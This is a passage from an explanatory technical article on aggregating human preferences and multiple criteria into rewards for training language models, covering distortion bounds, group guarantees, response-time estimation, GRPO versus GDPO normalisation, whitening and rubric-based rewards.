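(β ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β ÷ 2 when β is large. The proof uses a population in which all comparisons look like coin flips. With β = 4.6, suppose that 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority picks the special response 99% of the time, and the majority rejects it 51.1% of the time. These effects cancel out, so it wins half its comparisons, as does every other response.

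The special response has an average utility of 0.0229, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of the others. But nobody can identify it from the comparisons, and with many responses a guess will almost always be wrong. The factor is 2.34 because the curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so the majority's tiny preference shifts its choices 2.34 times as much per unit of utility as the minority's strong one.

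If users make two or more comparisons each, a method might find the special response from the pattern in each person's choices. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other by majority vote. Standard reward learning is one such method.

Standard reward learning has higher distortion than the general lower bound. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it picks the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at least about β when β is large. This distortion is at most the square of the general lower bound.

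| How often users pick a perfect response over a worthless one | β | Lower bound for every method (one comparison per user) | Upper limit for standard reward learning without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

Nash learning from human feedback exactly matches the lower bound on distortion. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that the Copeland rule, which developers apply when they train on majority labels, has at most twice the distortion of the lower bound. The Borda rule would have infinite distortion if users never made mistakes.

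### Why the penalty can make the loss much larger

Developers normally penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, and with this penalty the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example of three responses, which we can work through numerically at β = 4.6.

| Response | Value to 96% of users | Value to 4% of users | Average utility |
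|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Suppose C appears 200 times as often as A or B in the training comparisons. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C. A wins 4.6% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 4.9%. The reward model therefore scores B slightly above A, although A would win 70% of direct comparisons between them.

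Without a penalty, this error would do no harm, because training would lead to C. But suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and C practically never. With the penalty, training can then move the policy from A to B but not to C. The policy ends up with an average utility of 0.04, less than a fifth of the achievable 0.21.

The loss has no upper limit if developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing each independently. This also matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to visitors' choices between two anonymous chatbots. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

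### From worst cases to practice

A distortion of 2.34 describes the least favourable population, which may be very different from a real one, so it does not mean that chatbots deliver less than half the benefit they could. Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 "quite reasonable" as a worst-case guarantee. The exponential result also requires a large mismatch between the responses that people compare and those the starting model produces. It is an open question whether standard reward learning can do as badly when the two match.

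The ratio can also be large when the difference is small. In the coin-flip example, the special response is only 0.013 better on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the worst response were worth 0.5 to everyone and the gaps between responses stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 2.34 to 1.03. The comparisons would not change, because people's choices depend only on the gaps.

But the theory leaves out some sources of error. It treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for mistakes that a reward model makes on responses nobody compared. It also assumes that everyone is equally consistent and that their utilities share a scale. Economists dispute whether utilities can be compared between people in this way.

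There is little evidence from more realistic settings. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Bai and colleagues' comparisons using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A standard reward model based on Llama-3-8B still agreed with the average of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs. The losses were modest, but results for length preferences are weak evidence about cases like the grant, where a minority has far more at stake than everyone else.

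### Guarantees for groups

The average can be high even when a particular group gets poor results. If the college chatbot knew which users had low incomes, it could mention the grant only to them, and the average gain would rise from 1.2 to 2.0. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies chatbots that can adapt this way because they can access a user's settings or saved memories.

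A user can belong to several groups at once, such as low-income students, parents and Spanish speakers, so developers cannot train a separate policy for each group. Ten such groups can overlap in up to 1,024 combinations. Brodkey and colleagues train a single policy that takes a user's groups into account. They ensure that, within any group, no fixed alternative would win clearly more than half its comparisons against this policy. With one comparison per user, every group then has the same distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population.

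If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the bound is no better than before. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the policy can move far enough from the starting model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but halving a group's size doubles the number of users that must be sampled.

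Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-off group, the best fixed choice was 1.08 times as good as what the method delivered, compared with 1.28 times for ordinary Nash learning. Developers must name the groups in advance and know which group each person belongs to, both in training and in use, so a company that does not ask about income cannot use the method to protect low-income students.

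### Asking the same person again

Asking each person the same question twice shows whether a narrow result comes from mild preferences or strong opposing ones. In the first population in the earlier table, where everyone slightly prefers A, people would repeat their answer 52% of the time. In the second, where people strongly disagree, they would repeat it 98.7% of the time. But in the third they would repeat it 99.7% of the time, which is so close to the figure for the second population that asking twice barely helps to show which side feels more strongly.

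Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how widely preferences vary, and then partly correct for the flattening of the curve. In a small simulation, the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average utility. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that repeating questions and letting people abstain each separate kinds of disagreement that look the same in forced choices, and that doing both separates more kinds than either alone.

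With enough repetitions, developers could estimate each person's strength of preference. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, give several ways to do this, including the formula

estimated gap = (H(wins) − H(losses)) ÷ β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

At β = 1, someone who picks a response seven times out of ten is estimated to prefer it by 0.76, and someone who picks it ten times out of ten by 2.93. The average of these estimates approaches the true average gap in utility as the number of repetitions grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1 ÷ the smallest difference in average utility, and that no method can improve on this rate.

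Even so, the number of answers needed can be impractical. In the college example, this formula favours mentioning the grant only if each user answers the same question at least 31 times. Low-income students choose the grant almost every time, so it takes many identical answers to show that they gain 10 units rather than 3. Aiyer and Shao also assume that β is known and that each answer is independent of the last, but people asked the same question 31 times would probably remember their earlier answers. They cite a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 in which 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

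### Using only unanimous panels

Developers who can identify types of user could instead ask one person of each type about every pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that they can then learn the average utility by keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the flattening cancels out:

chance that all choose A ÷ chance that all choose B = exp(sum of everyone's gaps in favour of A)

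In a panel of four well-off users and one low-income student, the gaps add up to 10 − 4 = 6, so unanimous verdicts favour mentioning the grant by about 400 to 1. But the panel is unanimous only about once in 190 attempts, when all four well-off users choose against their own preference. The method therefore discards almost all the data and relies on these rare mistakes occurring exactly as often as the model predicts.

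In the simulation with three types of user, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average from 89.6% to 93.9%. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on such data can reliably find the right policy only if it ignores the disagreements. Developers can avoid discarding the disagreements by fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores, but they must then train and store more models.

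### Choosing the best of three

Asking people to pick a favourite from three responses reveals correlations between their preferences that pairwise comparisons can miss. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of responses A, B and C. If their tastes for the three are unrelated, each response will be the favourite of a third of them. If A and B are nearly the same, C will be the favourite of half, and A and B of a quarter each.

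*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-three choices, unlike pairwise comparisons, are enough to recover the average utility of each response and the correlations between the responses' utilities, up to a common scale. Developers can use the correlations to predict what else a person will like from their earlier choices.

The proof assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so the college example could not arise. Best-of-three choices can therefore show how large a difference is when utilities are distributed this way, but the theorem does not cover populations in which a minority has unusually strong preferences.

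### Timing the choice

People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate average utility from a single choice per anonymous rater. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the two options. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility between the options is larger.

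This model predicts the same choices as the Bradley–Terry model, but it also predicts how long people take to decide. These times add information when a preference is so strong that choices reveal little more about its strength. Raising a person's gap from 5 to 10 units hardly changes how often they pick their favourite, but it halves their average decision time. In the college example, low-income students would decide more than four times as fast as the other users.

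Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted choices average to the true average gap, no matter how preferences vary. On simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between rewards at different times, their estimates came close to those of a method that was given the threshold in advance. Estimates from choices alone stayed biased regardless of the amount of data.

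The main result requires everyone to have the same threshold. Otherwise, a cautious person who deliberates for longer would seem to care less. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for this and for time spent taking in the options. Adjusting for reading time would matter a lot for chatbot responses, since reading two long texts probably takes much longer than choosing between them. The fastest choices also receive the largest weights, so a rater who clicks without reading would appear to have a very strong preference. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet check how serious these problems are.

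### Stated margins and the case against recording strength

The simplest option is to ask raters how much better one response is. This would give the right answer in the college example if users reported their gaps of 1 and 10 accurately. But many interfaces offer only a few grades. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and the top grade, "much better", counts as 3, the low-income students can report no more than 3, and the average becomes −0.2. The top grade would have to count for more than 4 to reverse the result. Asking for strength of preference also brings back the problem that raters use scales differently.

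People who know that strong preferences count for more also have a reason to exaggerate. If the well-off users reported a loss of 3 units instead of 1, the average would fall from 1.2 to −0.4 and the chatbot would leave out the grant. The low-income students could respond by claiming a gain of 20. Raters could also exaggerate when strength is inferred from repeated questions or response times, by giving the same answer every time or answering quickly. Paid raters with no stake in the result may have little reason to exaggerate, but users have a reason if they want the chatbot to suit them.

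Averaging utilities can cause trouble even when people report them honestly. If 1% of users would gain 100 units from a response and everyone else would lose 1, the response raises average utility by 0.01, and a developer who maximises the average would give it to everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. By their analysis, pooled comparisons usually give extreme preferences less weight than averaging utilities would. That hurts the low-income students, but it also stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding what everyone else sees.

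Developers can limit both problems by capping the strength of preference any one person can report. The cap has to be high enough for the low-income students' gain to show, and it works only if most people don't exaggerate. If everyone reports the maximum, all reports count equally and the result is again 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant.

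## How are several criteria weighed into one reward?

Even if developers knew exactly how strongly each person felt, they would still have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a gain in safety. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

reward = weight on helpfulness × helpfulness score + weight on safety × safety score

The weights determine how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 2 on safety, one extra point of safety makes up for two lost points of helpfulness. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) similarly defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for a lesser achievement on another.

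The weight needed for a given trade-off between helpfulness and safety depends on their scales. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 10, and the developers replace the safety scale with one from 0 to 100. To keep the same trade-off, they have to cut the weight on safety from 2 to 0.2. If they leave it at 2, a gain of a tenth of the safety scale counts as much as 20 points of helpfulness, which is twice the whole helpfulness scale.

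### Why importance is not a weight

How important safety is to people depends on how much of it is at stake, so asking them how important it is in general does not determine its weight. Most people would accept a much less helpful answer to avoid being told a dangerous dose, but not to get a second reminder to see a doctor.

Decision analysts often rescale each criterion so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose safety scores range from 8 to 10 for responses to cooking questions and from 0 to 10 for responses to medical ones. After rescaling, one unit of safety represents 2 original points for cooking questions and 10 for medical ones, so the weight on safety must be five times as large for medical questions to keep the same trade-off between safety and the other criteria.

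People do not make this adjustment well. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people changed their weights by less than the theory requires when the range changed. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three ways of asking for weights and found that weights from direct questions about importance did not change with the range at all. PRISM's participants answered this kind of question when they rated how important factuality, fluency and helpfulness were to them. Their answers show what they care about, but a developer who used them as weights would be guessing how much of one criterion to trade for another.

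*A careful look at the importance of criteria and weights* (2013) reports a more direct test. Participants said which of two criteria was more important and then chose between pairs of alternatives. The researchers estimated the weights that best explained these choices and found reason to doubt both that the size of a weight reflects importance and that people can reliably state their own weights.

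In an older experiment, *Weighting Multiple Criteria* compared six ways of asking experts to weigh criteria for air defence systems and for a personnel appointment. The weights did not differ significantly between methods, and ranking the criteria was by far the fastest. This agreement seems encouraging, but all six methods could share a fault, and the experiment did not test whether the experts would have changed their weights for a different range of options.

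### How summing first hides differences

Reinforcement learning adds a further complication, because most current training pipelines rescale the rewards again after adding them up. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm from 2024, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each response:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation in the group

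Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and larger advantages have a larger effect.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, shows that normalizing a sum of several rewards can produce the same training signal whether one response met one more criterion than another or two more. Suppose two responses can each earn one point for accuracy and one for format. If their totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If their totals are 0 and 2, the differences from the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

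GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order of the steps:

1. For each criterion separately, subtract the group's average score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the criteria's weights and add them up.
3. Rescale these totals across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding criteria does not make the training steps larger.

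The table shows the advantages for two responses, leaving out the third step, which doesn't affect the comparison.

| Totals of the two responses | Sum first (GRPO) | Normalise each criterion first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GDPO does not preserve every difference between responses. Liu and colleagues write that it still produces non-zero advantages for three responses that each have a total of 1, where the first two meet one criterion and the third meets the other. With equal weights, however, the normalised scores on the two criteria are exact opposites, so they add up to zero for all three responses, the same result as under GRPO.

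### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained two small language models to call external software tools. The models could earn between −3 and 3 points for calling the right tools with the right inputs, and one point for using the required format. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting.

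They also tried a simpler repair for the smaller model, in which GRPO subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This does distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model's accuracy was 29.3% and it got the format right in 0% of answers.

The second experiment used two competing criteria. Three models solved mathematics problems and earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table gives the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

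| Model | Correct before training | Correct, GRPO | Correct, GDPO | Too long before training | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both made answers much shorter and somewhat less accurate, but GDPO reduced accuracy less. Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten of them, lower in four and equal in one, so Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is true of length but not of accuracy. In a third experiment, on programming with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs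 and fewer overlong answers.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found a similar benefit when training a model without correct answers. They rewarded the model for agreeing with its other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for being confident, on a much wider scale. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much effect on training as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell. Normalising each reward before adding them prevented this.

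### What normalising does to the weights

GDPO stops a criterion from dominating just because its scores are widely spread, as Ana's ratings did when they decided the microwave question. But it also changes what the weights mean. Each weight now applies to a standard deviation on its criterion instead of a point, and the size of that standard deviation depends on how the other responses to the same prompt scored.

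Suppose the policy writes 16 responses, of which one meets criterion A and eight meet criterion B. If each response scores 1 for meeting a criterion and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is 0.25 for A and 0.52 for B. Normalisation divides each score by its standard deviation, so meeting A is worth 4 units and meeting B is worth 1.9, even if the developers gave them equal weights. The rarer success therefore counts about twice as much. This may help the model learn something difficult, but the fact that few responses meet a criterion isn't evidence that people value it more.

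The rate of exchange also drifts during training as the policy improves. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's developers removed this source of drift when they trained a medical chatbot. Before training, they had the starting model answer a set of questions and recorded the average and standard deviation of each reward. Throughout training, they normalised the rewards with these fixed numbers but still adjusted the weights.

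Changing a weight may also have little effect. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only when they lowered the weight to 0.25. They attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to write shorter answers much faster than to solve harder problems. If a shorter answer is just as likely to be correct, any positive weight on length will favour it.

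Instead of setting weights by hand, Xu and colleagues tried adjusting them during training until every reward contributed equally, but the result was unstable. The model learned formatting quickly, so the procedure cut the weight on formatting and raised the weight on medical reasoning, which the model could not yet do well. Formatting then got worse, the procedure raised its weight again, and the cycle repeated. They replaced this scheme with one that gives more weight to criteria where the model is furthest from a target score.

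### Skewed scores and tiny differences

Standard deviations are a poor summary of lopsided scores. In the group where one response out of 16 meets a criterion, that response gets a normalised score of 3.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. That one response accounts for half of the total signal on the criterion, so if the judge made a mistake about it, half the signal is wrong.

Very small differences cause the opposite problem. If all responses score between 0.80 and 0.82, normalisation stretches these differences until they count as much as a difference between 0 and 1 on another criterion. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation sets a minimum error for each prompt's training signal, and that this minimum rises as the rewards vary less. Other things being equal, halving the standard deviation quadruples the minimum squared error.

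Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, propose a remedy for skewed scores that they used on LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. Their method, RDPO, sorts the scores in a group and measures the gap between each score and the next. It shrinks large gaps by taking a logarithm:

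adjusted gap = log(1 + gap ÷ (constant × typical spread across the batch))

If the constant is 1, a gap of ten typical spreads counts about 3.5 times as much as a gap of one. RDPO then places the responses along a bell curve according to the adjusted gaps. This keeps some information about how far apart the scores are, which a ranking would discard, and prevents one extreme score from making up most of the signal, as can happen when dividing by the standard deviation. A second step corrects for overlap between criteria.

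The developers tested both steps together on a smaller model from the same family.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 59.6 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| Hard requests (ArenaHard) | 12.9 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 30.1 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 21.5 |

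The largest gain was in following instructions, and either step alone produced more than half of that gain. Creative writing got worse with every method, most of all with RDPO. On the full-sized model, however, creative writing scored 89.0 with RDPO, up from 82.5 with GRPO, while results for mathematics and programming were mixed. Bai, Liu and colleagues did not report a GDPO run at that size, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from normalising each reward separately, as GDPO already does.

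### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose developers give equal weights to helpfulness, politeness and friendliness. If polite responses are nearly always friendly, the weighted sum in effect counts manners twice and helpfulness once. RDPO's second step addresses this with a statistical technique called whitening, which *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and colleagues, 2026) studies in detail.

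Whitening replaces the original scores with new ones that are uncorrelated but stay as close as possible to the originals. Developers then apply their weights to the new scores. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.6. Weighting the whitened scores is then equivalent to giving the original normalised scores weights of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.20 for format. Format gets less additional credit because accurate responses already tend to be well formatted.

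This correction can go too far. If two criteria have weights a and b, with a larger than b, the second one gets a negative weight whenever

correlation > 2ab ÷ (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening makes the second weight negative when the correlation between the two criteria is above 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01, and training then pushes the model to do worse on the second criterion.

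Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model on school mathematics. The model earned a format reward only if its answer was also correct, so at first the two rewards were almost perfectly correlated. Whitening gave the format reward a negative weight, and the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format, so the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. With GDPO, both rewards increased.

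When models were trained to call software tools using three rewards, whitening achieved a higher total reward during training than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, by 3.8% on average. But its accuracy on new questions was 0.438, against 0.446 for GDPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With four rewards, whitening scored about 0.03 lower than GDPO on new questions in the two runs that Olaleye and colleagues checked, and plain GRPO did at least as well as GDPO. They don't recommend whitening for improving accuracy. Their method also changed how the rewards were normalised, and with three or four rewards they did not test the effects of whitening and normalisation separately.

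They also point out that correlated rewards may need no correction. If the weights are rates of exchange between points, a response that gains a point on each of two criteria should get credit for both, however often the two gains occur together. An answer that is accurate and complete is better than one that is only accurate, even if accurate answers are usually complete. Adding both scores counts the same gain twice only if they measure the same thing, in which case developers can merge them.

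Other corrections are less drastic. Xu and colleagues divide each reward's weight by one plus the sum of its correlations with the other rewards. Two nearly identical rewards with a correlation of 0.98 each keep about half their weight, and no weight can become negative. But the formula treats positive and negative correlations the same way, so it also cuts the weights of two criteria that conflict, such as helpfulness and safety. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a correction that multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor and can be added to GDPO. This changes the size of the training step but not the balance between criteria. The paper claims only that the two methods are compatible, not that combining them always works better.

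### What no weighted sum can select

Some choices are out of reach whatever the weights. Suppose three responses have these scores for helpfulness and safety:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| M | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose response A scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, B scores 0 on helpfulness and 10 on safety, and M scores 4 on both. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w for A, 10 − 10w for B and 4 for M. M beats A only if w is below 0.4 and beats B only if w is above 0.6, so no value of w ranks M first. A rule that ranks responses by their lowest score does rank M first, because M's lowest score is 4 while A and B each have a 0.

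If we plot the responses as points, with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, the response with the highest weighted sum is the last point touched by a straight line sliding toward higher scores. The weights set the line's slope. M lies below the straight line from A to B, so whatever the weights, the sliding line reaches A or B after M. If M scored 6 on both criteria, it would lie above the line from A to B and win with equal weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains this limit geometrically too. No response in the table is worse than another on both criteria, so all three are "Pareto optimal", but fixed weights can find only those where the boundary bulges outward.

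This matters if people care about each response rather than the average. A policy that gives A and B equally often averages 5 on both criteria, which is better than M's 4. But half its users get a dangerous answer and the other half get a useless one. A developer who wants every answer to be tolerable on both criteria would prefer M.

Ranking by the lowest score has drawbacks too. It ranks M above a response that scores 10 on helpfulness and 3.9 on safety, although that response is far more helpful and barely less safe. It also compares helpfulness scores directly with safety scores, so it depends on their scales at least as much as a weighted sum does.

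Tchebycheff scalarisation, a related method, tries to minimise the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point such as (10, 10). With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 points for both A and B but 6 for M, so M wins. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies with several objectives, found that a smoothed version worked most reliably when many of the best options lay on inward-curving parts of the boundary. But *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that non-linear methods with good theoretical properties failed in its own training runs. One method needed a change to work at all, and that change introduced more random variation than the training algorithm could control.

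### Thresholds and constraints

Developers can also refuse to trade some criteria against others. If they require a safety score of at least 4 and then choose the most helpful response that qualifies, they get M. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for its 2023 Llama 2 models. According to Olaleye and colleagues, it combined them with a threshold rule instead of a weighted sum.

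Safe RLHF, a method published in 2024, treated balancing helpfulness and harmlessness as a constrained optimisation problem. One way to do this is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Training can enforce the limit by raising the weight on safety while the policy is too harmful and lowering it once it no longer is.

A constraint on the average is much weaker than a threshold for each response. If average safety has to be at least 4, the most helpful policy in the example gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its average helpfulness is 6, but 60% of users get a response with a safety score of 0. At any moment the policy is still maximising a weighted sum, so this kind of constraint can't select M either.

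Recent training methods often make one reward conditional on another. Liu and colleagues tried this with their mathematics models by giving the point for length only when the answer was also correct. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME:

| Method | Length reward | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Always available | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
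| GDPO | Always available | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

For both methods, making the reward conditional raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points and allowed more overlong answers. It also made the weights work as intended, so that lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of overlong answers, which it had not done before.

Conditional rewards also have drawbacks. If every response in a group fails the main criterion, none can earn the secondary reward, so the model learns nothing about it from that prompt. A reward that can be earned only by passing another test will also be correlated with that test. Olaleye and colleagues identify this dependence as the main source of the correlations in their experiments, including those that caused whitening to backfire.

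### Rubrics

In 2025 and 2026, many developers began to train models with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a particular prompt. Another language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria a response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses this method for questions that have no single correct answer, including medical ones. The standard formula is

reward = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive weights

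A criterion that describes something to avoid can have a negative weight, and the developers clip the result to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rubric for the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets gives 5 points for warning about the interaction, 3 for recommending a pharmacist, 2 for suggesting another painkiller and 2 for plain language. A response that gives only the warning scores 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42, while one that meets every criterion except the warning scores 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, even though the warning was the point of the question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, because a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones.

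The obvious repair is a higher weight. With 8 points for the warning, the first response would win. But the developers would have to choose the weight again whenever they added a criterion, since enough minor points can outweigh any fixed number. Several recent methods use a gate instead:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them.
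- *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that work with images, cancels all the credit a response has earned if it commits an error that the rubric lists as a pitfall.
- For LongCat-Flash, Bai, Liu and colleagues set the rubric reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. If the rubric reward is below 0.5, the separate score for general quality can't exceed it, so good style cannot make up for missing content.

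A gate increases the effect of the judge's mistakes on the reward. Under the first of these rules, a response that scores 0.51 on one essential criterion can keep its full reward, but one that scores 0.49 gets nothing.

Xu and colleagues found that their medical chatbot wrote long, repetitive answers early in training, because every additional fact could earn points. They therefore used a softer method, capping the credit for extra material both within each category and at twice the points a response earns for essential facts. A response with 2 essential points can earn at most 4 for extra material, and one with no essential points earns nothing for it. Such a cap is a saturating transformation, meaning that further gains on a criterion count for less and eventually for nothing.

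Criteria may also depend on each other. An answer might give the wrong dose and still earn points on a plain checklist for clearly explaining why that dose is safe. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph and uses it to adjust the judge's scores before adding them up.

Two criteria with equal weights may still have unequal influence. Suppose the judge scores one criterion 0.9 if a response meets it and 0.2 if it doesn't, and scores another 0.6 or 0.5. Meeting the first then adds seven times as much to the total as meeting the second. This can happen even when the judge is right about every criterion, so a more accurate judge would not solve the problem. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies this effect and proposes clipping each score before adding it.

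Developers can also let the judge weigh the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* compares the weighted sum with "implicit aggregation", in which the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, with labels for how much each criterion matters, and returns one overall score. Developers then don't have to tune the weights, but they can't look up how much of one criterion the judge will trade for another.

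### Who sets the weights

When raters make overall comparisons, they weigh the criteria themselves, as Ben did when he preferred the safer microwave answer. When developers score each criterion separately, the weights must be written down, and in recent technical papers the developers usually do this.

Developers often choose the weights by experiment. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric method for training safe AI agents, gives each group of criteria a weight between 0 and 3. Its developers chose these weights by comparing the results of different settings, and varied them by type of task so that the balance between safety and usefulness could change. Joarder and colleagues weighted their two rewards equally, which they also describe as an empirical choice.

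Xu and colleagues tested four sets of weights for their medical rubric against pairs of responses that people had already compared.

| Essential facts : important facts : extras : penalties | Pairs ranked correctly for each pair ranked wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 2 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 : 2 | 3 |
| 3 : 1 : 1 : 3 | Slightly less than 3 |
| 3 : 2 : 1 : 3 | Slightly more than 3 |

They adopted the second set. Doubling two of the weights raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from about 67% to 75%, but further changes made little difference. This suggests that approximate weights may be good enough once the most serious criteria are weighted more heavily.

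Weighting also can't correct for problems the judge fails to detect. The rubric system ranked responses correctly 4.74 times as often as wrongly when one of them badly misunderstood the question. The ratio was 1.25 when the responses differed in medical risk, and when one response contradicted itself, the system was wrong twice as often as it was right.

Choosing weights in this way returns part of the decision to the people who compared the pairs, because the developers pick the weights that best reproduce those people's verdicts. This is a simple form of fitting a linear reward model to pooled comparisons. If the people disagreed about how much risk is acceptable, the weights will reflect whichever view was more common, and readers won't be able to tell from the final numbers that there was a disagreement.

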